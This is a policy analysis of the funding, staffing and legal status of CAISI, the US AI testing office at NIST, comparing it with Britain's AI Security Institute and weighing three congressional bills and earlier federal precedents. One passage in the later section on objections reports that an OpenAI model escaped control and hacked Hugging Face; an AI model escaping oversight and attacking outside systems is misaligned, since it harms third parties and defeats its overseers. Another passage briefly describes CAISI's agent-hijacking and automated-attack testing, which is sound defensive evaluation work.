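Trump's September 2026 order on terminology shows that even a name in a statute can matter. The order applied only to official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, and only as far as the law allowed, according to the text quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). No statute set the office's name, so it became CAISSI.

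Burns's removal would have been the hardest to prevent. Congress rarely protects the head of a small office inside an agency from dismissal, and the Supreme Court has grown more skeptical of such protections. A duty to publish would have been much easier to write into law. Officials could still have delayed reports or classified parts of them, but Budd and Khanna could have cited a legal deadline when they asked the administration to explain itself.

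## What the allocations buy, and where else money can come from

CAISI's $10 million allocation can support a staff of perhaps 15 to 35, depending on how much the office spends on computing, contracts and equipment. NIST does not list CAISI's staff separately in its budget papers. NIST plans to employ the equivalent of 82 full-time workers across all its AI work in FY2026, and CAISI gets about a fifth of NIST's AI budget.

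### A rough budget

The most useful cost figures are in NIST's FY2027 request. NIST wants a $16.1 million increase for CAISI, including $5.1 million for staff, or roughly $203,000 per full-time worker. Twenty-nine of the 34 new positions are technical, including AI research scientists and specialists in offensive cybersecurity. The other five are for managers, analysts and support staff.

The table applies these figures to $10 million. It assumes that CAISI receives the full sum and no other funding, that its existing staff cost as much as the proposed new ones, that 85 percent of its existing staff are technical, and that they all work the full year. The first column uses NIST's split between staff and other costs, and the other two use illustrative splits.

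| | NIST's split | Half on staff | Mostly staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on staff | 32% | 50% | 70% |
| Pay and benefits | $3.2 million | $5.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Computing, contracts, equipment and overhead | $6.8 million | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Full-time staff | 16 | 25 | 34 |
| Technical staff | 13 | 21 | 29 |

NIST's split probably overstates the other costs of an established office, since an expansion requires new equipment and NIST would pay many of the new staff for only part of the first year. In FY2025, NIST committed $38.2 million to AI and employed the equivalent of 67 full-time workers, or about 18 for every $10 million. A technical staff of 15 to 20 is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the allocation buys. The actual office may be larger because it also has money and help from elsewhere.

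NIST does not separate computing from its other costs. If CAISI rented 64 advanced AI chips all year at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, it would pay about $1.7 million, more than half of the non-staff money in the last column. It needs these chips mainly to run Chinese models that it can download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. American developers give it access to their own models.

### Recruiting on federal pay

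In December 2025 CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Applicants had to be US citizens willing to work in Washington or San Francisco. The top figure was the ceiling for most career federal salaries that year. A larger allocation would therefore let CAISI hire more people, but not outbid AI companies for them. If every employee earned the maximum, the middle budget in the table would support about 19 people instead of 25.

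Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. He said AI testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the office needed to attract them for "tours of duty", or temporary spells in government. Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. At the cost per worker in NIST's request, that would pay for about 155 staff.

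More money might not fill the posts quickly. NIST had 81 AI positions in FY2025 but employed the equivalent of 67 full-time workers, though the administration was also cutting staff that year. In March 2026 it was still asking its outside advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster. Short tours of duty could help and would bring in people who know the latest systems, but many of them would expect to return to the companies they had been testing.

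The office has still produced a wide range of work. In its March briefing for those advisers, NIST (2026) described automated tests of models' skills in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, alongside the national security tests. CAISI had also built a replica of Google's office software, filled with thousands of realistic files, to measure how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent working there. Another system evolves new attacks automatically and records how much effort it takes to break each model, which fixed security tests often miss because real attackers adapt.

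CAISI also leads a task force on national security testing that includes the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War. It has published draft guidance on automated evaluations and received about 400 responses to its questions about securing AI agents. Transformer reports that people in Washington rate CAISI's technical staff highly. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

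### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from the same month as its American counterpart, CAISI, but is much larger. In July 2026 Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. British budget figures broadly support the funding claim. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to spend £60 million (about $80 million, at an assumed $1.33 to the pound) on research and development at the institute in 2026–27, down from £69 million (about $92 million) the year before (DSIT 2026).

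The ratio of AISI's budget to CAISI's depends on what counts as CAISI's budget. Transformer used about $15 million, adding half of a $10 million government loan to the year's allocation. On that basis, AISI's current budget is 5.3 times CAISI's, and its previous one was 6.1 times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) counted only the $10 million allocation and put the British budget at about eight times as much, which is also consistent with AISI's current budget. DSIT's spending figures cannot confirm the staff ratio. If Transformer is right about both the budget and staff ratios, AISI spends nearly twice as much per employee as CAISI, which leaves it more for computing and outside research.

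AISI has this money even though it has no regulatory powers and apparently no statute of its own. It grew out of a government task force set up in April 2023 and operated as a research organization inside DSIT, according to OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). A petition to make it a statutory body had only 15 signatures at one count, according to Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025).

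Parliament votes on DSIT's budget every year, but the government plans spending several years ahead. Its 2025 Spending Review set day-to-day departmental budgets through 2028–29 and capital budgets through 2029–30. AISI can therefore plan with more confidence than CAISI, which may not know its funding until months into the year. AISI's money is still not guaranteed, because DSIT describes its research figures as context rather than a firm commitment and can move money between programs during the year. The 13 percent cut to AISI's research budget was part of the Spending Review settlement.

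British ministers can also reorganize the institute's parent department. After they did so in July 2026, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that the transition would take a year, or the equivalent of three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported.

Recruitment is easier for the AI Security Institute in one respect, because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Its staff include former OpenAI and Google employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

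AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the time of DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic's documentation for recent models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This may understate CAISI's contribution, since its agreements provide for sharing results with developers in confidence. But AISI's size probably does make a difference, and it reached that size because British ministers chose to fund it, without first passing a law.

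### Money from outside the annual allocation

CAISI can supplement its allocation in several ways, most of which don't require a new law. But the kinds of industry help that are easiest to get also create the clearest conflicts of interest.

| Source | Amount | How long it lasts | New law needed? | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million in 2024 | One award, partly repayable | Only to keep the fund open | Low |
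| Payments from other agencies | No public total for CAISI | One agreement at a time | No | Moderate if the paying agency wants to use the model |
| Staff on loan | Some or all of their pay | Usually months or a few years | No | High if an AI company is the employer |
| Free model access | Testing costs saved | Until the developer ends it | No | High, since critical findings could cost CAISI its access |
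| Budget reconciliation | Whatever Congress chooses | Usually one payment | Yes | Low |
| Voluntary testing fees | Cost of each test | While developers want tests | Probably not | High |
| Compulsory industry levy | Set by Congress | As long as the law | Yes | Lower, since companies could not stop paying |

#### The Technology Modernization Fund

The Technology Modernization Fund helps federal agencies replace old computer systems and adopt new technology. In 2024, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the fund, awarded $10 million to build evaluation tools, test models and write guidance, the same amount as CAISI's first annual allocation. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) justified the award as a way to help agencies check AI systems before using them.

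NIST has to pay some of the money back. According to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), from February 2024 GSA required agencies to repay at least half of any new award unless GSA and OMB approved an exception. NIST therefore probably owes at least $5 million, which will presumably come out of its later budgets. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* lists repayment at 20 percent and shows that NIST had received the full award and committed $6.2 million of it.

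NIST's budget papers include a $4.3 million transfer from GSA in FY2025, probably part of this award, but none for FY2026. So any award money CAISI spends this year is most likely left over from earlier transfers. If so, Transformer's $15 million is an estimate of what the office can spend this year, but NIST will not receive that much again in FY2027 unless its allocation rises.

A second award from the Technology Modernization Fund looks unlikely to be as generous. The fund's authority was due to expire at the end of September 2026, and GAO warned that the fund could make no new investments without renewal. MeriTalk reported that appropriators in both chambers have proposed $5 million for the entire fund in FY2027. CAISI's 2024 award alone was twice that. GSA also now prefers that agencies repay their awards in full. The fund's latest call for AI proposals asked for projects that would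 speed up agencies' adoption of AI (Technology Modernization Fund, 2026), so CAISI would have to present its work mainly as a service to federal users.

#### Budget reconciliation

CAISI has already benefited indirectly from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by a simple majority. The fund paid for the 2024 award with money from the American Rescue Plan Act, which Democrats passed that way in 2021. Reconciliation also lets authorizing committees write money directly into their parts of the bill, bypassing the appropriators who usually control spending. The Senate Commerce Committee could use it to fund CAISI for several years at once.

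From January 2027 Democrats could pass a reconciliation bill without Republican votes, although Trump could veto it. Senate rules also exclude provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental to a policy change. Such a bill could therefore fund CAISI more easily than it could define the office's duties or protect its independence.

The administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through a defense reconciliation bill, according to MeriTalk. But House appropriators called the administration's reliance on reconciliation for defense "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in annual spending bills. The same objection applies to salaries. One large payment could buy CAISI a computing cluster, but CAISI would need another source of funding to keep paying its staff once the money ran out.

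#### Other agencies and borrowed staff

Federal agencies can generally buy services from one another, and NIST already receives $1.5 million a year from the Justice Department for its Office of Law Enforcement Standards. CAISI could charge the Department of War for testing a model the department planned to use. The money would have to serve the paying agency's purposes, so too much of it could draw CAISI away from general research. An agency that had already chosen a model might also want a quick and favorable result.

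CAISI has an agreement with GSA to support AI evaluations, but NIST has not published a price for that work. The other members of CAISI's national security task force contribute specialist knowledge, which may be worth more to CAISI than a small payment because it could not easily hire experts in every field it has to test.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites outside experts to join as guest researchers. Universities, nonprofits and other agencies can lend staff without CAISI creating permanent positions. An expert still paid by an AI company could have a conflict of interest, particularly if the work involves that company's models or a competitor's. CAISI could keep such experts off those evaluations, but a team of 20 might then have to do the work without the person who best understands the system.

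#### Help and fees from AI companies

Free access to developers' models saves CAISI money and lets it run tests that ordinary customers cannot. Under their agreements with CAISI, developers waive terms of service that normally forbid attempts to break their models' safeguards. CAISI can also test unreleased models, which it could not buy. But it cannot pay its staff with this access, and a developer can withdraw it. Congress could reduce the risk of withdrawal by making access compulsory, but this would turn a voluntary arrangement into regulation.

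Companies could also pay for tests. NIST has long charged customers for calibrating their instruments, and it could perhaps use the same authority to charge for voluntary AI evaluations. If these fees became a large part of CAISI's income, CAISI would have a financial reason to keep developers satisfied, because a developer that disliked a report could take its next model to a private tester.

A compulsory levy would weaken that incentive, because companies would have to pay regardless of what CAISI found. Britain funds some regulators in a similar way. DSIT expected about £231 million in retained income from the communications regulator Ofcom in 2026–27, and about £121 million in fees from the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection. CAISI would need a new law to impose a levy. Even then, Congress could require annual approval before CAISI spent the proceeds, so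 a levy would not necessarily free it from the appropriations calendar.

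## What an authorizing law would add, and why none has passed

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would write CAISI into law. By mid-September the full House had not voted on it, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was hoping to include it in a December package. Two other bills that would set up a federal AI body were waiting in committee. Each of the three bills would give the body it covers things that an annual allocation ordinarily cannot, but none would appropriate money.

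### What a statute can give an office

CAISI exists because two successive Commerce secretaries chose to have it, and a third could close it after notifying the appropriations committees. If a law required the secretary to establish a center, only Congress could abolish it, though a hostile secretary might still leave it with a handful of staff.

A statute can also list duties the center "shall" carry out. Such a list could require the center to test AI models, which NIST's present powers allow but do not require. Courts seldom force an agency to carry out a broadly worded duty, but committees and auditors could compare the center's work with the list.

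An authorizing law can let an agency pay selected experts more than federal limits allow, which a larger allocation cannot do. It can also set qualifications for a director and limit the reasons for dismissing one. Appropriators can request a report in an explanatory statement, but a statute can require the office to deliver one by a set date every year.

Congress could require developers to submit their models for testing. It could also make voluntary testing safer for them by shielding what they share with CAISI from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see government records. One of the act's exemptions covers material that another statute protects, and only Congress can pass such a statute.

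Most authorizing laws for an office also recommend a level of funding, but they do not provide the money. In the House, that recommendation can limit the office's funding, because a member may raise a point of order against an appropriation that exceeds the authorized amount.

Congress could instead waive its rules and write some of these terms into a spending act, but such provisions usually expire at the end of the fiscal year.

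### Three bills compared

Obernolte's H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has advanced further than any other authorizing bill in this Congress. In the Senate, Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

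The comparison below uses the texts of the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | H.R. 9363 | Future of AI Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Center in NIST | Center in NIST | Under secretary in the Commerce Department |
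| Lifespan | Five years | No end date | No end date |
| Recommended funding | $20 million a year, FY2027–2032 | None | None |
| Special hiring power | Up to 15 experts | NIST-wide limit rises from 15 to 30 | None |
| Head of the body | Commerce appoints; no protection from dismissal | No rules | Commerce secretary appoints; no protection from dismissal |
| Reports to Congress | Yearly, on budget, goals and AI trends | Yearly, on an outside consortium's work | Yearly, on safety incidents |
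| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for the largest developers, through private verifiers |
| Overrides state AI laws | No | No | Yes, in three areas |

### The House bill for CAISI

H.R. 9363 would give the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST, which would keep the initials CAISI. The center would measure risks to national and economic security, evaluate American and foreign systems, and compare their capabilities. It would offer developers voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests. CAISI already does much of this work, so the bill's main effect would be that NIST could no longer decide to stop it.

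That guarantee would last only five years. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the section on the center would expire in December 2031, nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which it recommends funding. NIST could presumably keep running the center under its general powers, as it does now.

The bill would have prevented few of the executive actions of 2025 and 2026. It would set the office's name in law and stop officials from dropping the listed duties, but it sets no minimum for staff or spending and gives the director no fixed term. The director "may" release an evaluation but would not have to, so the White House could press for another halt without asking anyone to break the law. The director would also gain a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which might lead officials there to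 consider the office's findings.

The bill would protect companies more firmly than it protects CAISI. Information that a developer shares would be exempt from public records requests, and CAISI would need the developer's consent to publish it. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. Developers would have less to fear from cooperating, but a regulator might be unable to act on CAISI's most worrying findings. The bill is unclear about whether these protections cover CAISI's own test results or only the material a company hands over.

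The hiring power would have a larger immediate effect. The Commerce secretary could appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president, well above the $195,200 maximum in CAISI's 2025 job advertisement. The current allocation can probably support only about that many technical staff in total. Read literally, the limit of 15 might apply to everyone the secretary appoints under that part of the bill, but the committee applied it only to experts.

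#### $20 million or $100 million

The bill, meant to strengthen the office, recommends $20 million a year. That is twice CAISI's current ceiling and $5 million more than House appropriators offered for FY2027, the bill's first year, but $7 million less than the administration requested.

Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" at the June markup and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. He also offered and withdrew a related amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts, far fewer than the center could employ with $100 million. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, favored a higher sum but did not want it to endanger the bill, and promised to settle the number later. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the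 increase, according to FedScoop.

The larger figure had appeared three weeks earlier in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan. The draft would have established CAISI and authorized $100 million a year for FY2027 to FY2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is $300 million over three years, compared with $120 million over six in H.R. 9363. Vedomosti repeated the $100 million figure in late November for the bill House Republicans hoped to pass, but it matches the June draft, not the text the committee approved.

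With either figure in law, Congress could still appropriate $10 million.

### The Senate bill

The Future of AI Innovation Act is the more permanent of the two CAISI bills because it would establish a center with no end date. Some of the 17 functions it lists are close to CAISI's current work, such as attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses and studying safeguards against chemical and biological threats. Others are far from it, including labels for AI-generated content, chip supply chains, fraud, and a list of occupations that need more training.

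The bill would add to NIST's duties but recommends no money for them. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Todd Young, reproduces an endorsement in which the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, complains that NIST lacks resources.

The bill would also define CAISI's mission as helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. A future NIST director could cite that wording to move staff from testing new models to writing guidance. Only CAISI and the company could see material that the company marked confidential, which might stop CAISI from sharing it with the other agencies on its national security task force. NIST would have to pay for computing at the Energy Department's laboratories unless the Commerce secretary waived the requirement.

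The bill is more careful about staffing. NIST already has temporary authority to hire up to 15 technical experts across the agency. The bill would raise that limit to 30 and extend the authority through 2035. It would also require temporary fellows to certify that they will not perform core government functions, and inspectors general to report each year on who pays the fellows. Those reports would help Congress spot conflicts of interest when outside employers lend experts to CAISI.

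The same four senators sponsored a version in 2024, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote, MeriTalk reported. That September, the House Science Committee approved a separate bill to establish a center. The committee's page for *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the supporters. Neither 2024 bill became law. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists an order to reprint the text as the latest action on the Senate's 2026 version.

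### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create a regulator. The act would cover developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, with stricter requirements for larger companies. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a private verification organization and give it access to their systems, staff and unredacted records.

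A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license those organizations, set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and receive reports of serious incidents. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The Commerce secretary, after consulting the under secretary, could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day.

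The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the limits on this power. The secretary would have to give written reasons, notify Congress, and hold a hearing if the developer asked for one, and a court could review a final order. These safeguards would protect developers, but the under secretary would have much less protection because the secretary could ignore the official's advice or appoint someone else.

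The bill creates this office in one line of its definitions. It recommends no funding, gives no special hiring power and sets no qualifications for the job. The under secretary could charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. No provision lets the office spend the fees without an appropriation, so they would probably go to the Treasury.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". It notes that the Senate confirms Commerce's other under secretaries, and that the June draft had given most of these tasks to CAISI, along with $100 million a year and higher pay for experts. The sponsors could reply that H.R. 9363, which came from the same draft, provides for CAISI separately. But that leaves the regulator itself without money. H.R. 9363 would also stop governments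 from regulating a company with information it gives CAISI. If Congress passed both bills as written, the under secretary might be unable to use some of the best evidence the department holds.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsors the bill, wanted a markup in September. By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

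### Why the bills are stuck

The draft Great American AI Act was 269 pages long and covered research, cybersecurity, schools, jobs and model safety. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan split most of it into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. This helped H.R. 9363 clear its committee three weeks after the draft appeared. But Obernolte then talked about recombining the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December, which would bring back the disputes the split had avoided.

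A bill that clears its committee still needs time on the floor. In September the House had one working week left before it broke for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 colleagues asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, Saxena reported. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were still revising their own AI bill. WLRN's account of the drafts describes responsibilities for companies and mentions no new federal office, but the bill could compete with Young and Cantwell's for floor time.

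Congress has no deadline for settling CAISI's legal status, as it has for spending bills, whose failure closes agencies. If H.R. 9363 fails, NIST will keep running CAISI under its existing powers. The annual allocation already funds the office, which removes much of the pressure to authorize it.

#### The fight over state laws

Many Republicans and technology companies want any federal AI law to preempt, or override, state laws. The June draft would have preempted state rules on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets.

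Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that states had protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled. Trahan's office replied that transparency and auditing rules work better at the federal level and that state attorneys general would still help enforce them. Some Republicans objected that regulation could undermine innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

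The industry's main argument for preempting state AI laws is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senators have been hard to persuade, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

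On 19 November 2026 Trahan published the outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu of California, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that set a limit on state protections.

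H.R. 9363 does not override state laws. If House leaders brought it up alone, they could probably get the two-thirds majority needed to pass it under suspension of the rules. But the House's 2024 bill was also narrow and widely supported, and it died before the Senate fought over the ten-year ban. Preemption therefore explains only part of why no law has passed. House leaders have also never treated CAISI's legal status as urgent enough for its own vote.

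### The last weeks of the session

All unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte said lawmakers had made significant progress, and House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill before then, according to Vedomosti.

The annual defense bill is an obvious place to add an authorizing law, because Congress passes one nearly every year and often attaches unrelated measures. The January 2021 law that H.R. 9363 would amend, which gave NIST its main AI duties, was part of that year's defense act.

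In late 2026, however, the AI provisions under negotiation for the defense bill concerned chips. Lau and colleagues list four proposals to restrict or track exports, and Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported adding chip restrictions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also says Congress might act on chip exports before January. Neither account mentions an attempt to add CAISI. Leaders could still include it in the package that Thune began to move on 3 December, but they would need agreement from both parties. Democrats, who take over both chambers within weeks, have little reason to accept preemption in return. A short section establishing CAISI would be easier to add than the combined package.

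The new Congress may want a different kind of office. Lieu is drafting a bill on AI testing, audits and disclosure. He also wants the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order companies to shut down dangerous systems. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent safety agency. These plans would put power in different departments, and so under different committees. Some incoming House chairs have already lobbied against a select committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

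### How much Congress would gain by acting now

Obernolte argues that the office needs a statute to give it a long-term mission that does not change with each president. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also supports a statute, but in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* the two men stress different work. Obernolte praised the office's model evaluations, which he wants the regulators of individual industries to use. Kratsios said the office should focus on standards. H.R. 9363 includes both, so each administration could choose which to favor. That flexibility makes the bill easier to pass but weakens the continuity Obernolte wants.

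Most of the objections are to the terms of a statute. One concern is that Congress will fix a mandate that soon looks out of date. The Senate's 2026 bill already contains an outdated reference to Executive Order 14110, which Trump rescinded 13 months before senators introduced the bill. A more serious problem is that both CAISI bills rely on voluntary testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped control and hacked Hugging Face, an AI tools company. Members of both parties have since backed compulsory incident reports and shutdown powers. If Congress passed H.R. 9363 in December, it might treat the question of testing as settled.

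H.R. 9363 would let the center decide which AI systems it covers and update that definition later. The director could take any other action needed for the center's basic tasks. The five-year limit would also force Congress to look at the law again. The center would still need another act of Congress to compel a test.

The other worry is that an authorizing law would override too much state law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argued in Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". H.R. 9363 on its own does well by that test, since it would bring better pay for 15 experts, legal protection for shared information and a yearly report to Congress without displacing any state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does much worse. States would permanently lose the power to make certain safety rules in exchange for a federal regulator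 that had no budget and would have to ask appropriators for one every year.

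## What earlier federal bodies show about money without a statute and a statute without money

Congress has often given an office money without a statute or a statute without money, and not always in the order it used for CAISI. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which pays for risky medical research, received money nine months before it had an authorizing law. The Office of the National Cyber Director existed in law for more than ten months before it had its own money. The Office of Technology Assessment still exists in law, but it closed in 1995 because Congress stopped funding it.

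### ARPA-H received money first and a statute within the year

President Biden requested $6.5 billion in his FY2022 budget to create ARPA-H, a health research agency modeled on the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Congress provided $1 billion in a March 2022 spending law, before any law had authorized the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2023).

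Appropriators did much more for ARPA-H than they later did for CAISI. In the text of the act, they let the president appoint its director, gave it flexible hiring and contracting powers, and exempted it from the peer review that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) normally requires. They also gave the health secretary 30 days to decide where in the department to put it. The sentence about CAISI in the explanatory statement has no comparable terms.

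On 15 March 2022, the day the spending law took effect, the Senate health committee approved a bill to authorize ARPA-H. The House passed its own in June. The two chambers disagreed mainly about whether ARPA-H should be part of NIH, which some members considered too cautious. They enacted a compromise that December in the year-end spending package, which also gave the agency another $1.5 billion. ARPA-H became part of NIH, but its director reports to the health secretary and its offices cannot be on NIH's campus.

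The statute also gave the director a four-year term and barred other agencies from requiring ARPA-H officials to get approval before testifying to Congress. CAISI could have benefited from similar protection in 2026, though this rule covers testimony and views on legislation, not research reports. The four-year term did not guarantee continuity. Biden announced the first director, Renee Wegrzyn, in September 2022, and a successor was in office by April 2026, less than four years later.

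ARPA-H's statute recommended $500 million a year for FY2024 to FY2028. Congress has given the agency three times that much every year so far, according to figures in its *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026).

| | President's request | House | Senate | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2022 | $6,500 million | $3,000 million | $2,400 million | $1,000 million |
| FY2023 | $5,000 million | $2,750 million | $1,000 million | $1,500 million |
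| FY2024 | $2,500 million | $500 million | $1,500 million | $1,500 million |
| FY2025 | $1,500 million | $500 million | $1,500 million | $1,500 million |
| FY2026 | $945 million | $945 million | $1,500 million | $1,500 million |

In FY2024 and FY2025, the House proposed exactly the authorized $500 million. House appropriators may not have taken the figure from the statute, but an authorized sum gives anyone who wants to spend less a credible figure to cite. In FY2026, the Trump administration requested a 37 percent cut and the House agreed, but the Senate's figure prevailed. The administration has requested the same cut for FY2027.

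ARPA-H is the best precedent for funding a body first and authorizing it later. But it was a presidential priority with a billion dollars to spend, and Congress was already working on serious bills to authorize it when it provided the money.

### The AI research resource is still waiting

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is a closer match for CAISI. It gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and AI models they could not otherwise afford. A federal task force recommended it in 2023, and Biden launched it through an executive order. Trump revoked the order, but the National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs the pilot, said the pilot kept operating, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

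Congress funds the pilot much as it funds CAISI, and through the same spending bill. For FY2026, the Senate committee's report included $30 million for the pilot and the House committee's included $25 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The final agreement provided up to $30 million, three times CAISI's ceiling.

Several of CAISI's supporters also back the pilot. Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, who signed the request for the AI Safety Institute's first $10 million, reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish the resource permanently. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, joined them. Jay Obernolte leads the House version with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The House Science Committee had that version on its agenda when it approved the CAISI bill in June. Technology trade groups support the legislation, but Congress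 has not passed it.

A program that mostly provides computing time also lacks a statute, even though it has similar sponsors, more money and a purpose that is easier to support. That makes CAISI's lack of a statute harder to attribute to anything specific to testing AI models. Annual funding keeps both programs running.

### The National Cyber Director had a title before a budget

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director on 1 January 2021, in the same defense act that gave NIST its main AI duties. The director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across agencies. The Senate confirmed Chris Inglis in June, and he took office on 12 July, before Congress had provided any funding, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Director Budget, Response Fund in Infrastructure Bill* (2021).

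The Office of the National Cyber Director received its money on 15 November 2021, 318 days after the statute that created it. The infrastructure law gave it $21 million, available until the end of September 2022. By then its director, Chris Inglis, had published a statement of the office's strategy, but he had little means of hiring people to carry it out. In December another law let the office borrow staff from other agencies. The office had about 55 employees by August 2022, according to GAO's *Leadership Is Needed to Address Cybersecurity Threats and Challenges*.

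The office had strong advocates during the gap. Angus King, a Maine independent, had co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an expert panel that recommended creating the post. *Senator King, Colleagues Negotiate More Than $20 Million* (2021), from his office, credits him and colleagues from both parties with getting the money into the infrastructure bill. Recent cyberattacks also helped, including one on Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 had not similarly helped CAISI's funding by early December.

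CAISI would probably avoid the cyber director's problem if Congress authorized it now, because it already has staff and an allocation. The regulator in the FRONTIER Act would be more exposed to it, because its 180-day deadline for writing rules could pass before any money arrived. The Commerce Department could lend the new office people and money in the meantime, but it would have to take them from other work.

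Once funded, the cyber director's office lasted. It still operates under its 2021 statute, with a Senate-confirmed director inside the White House.

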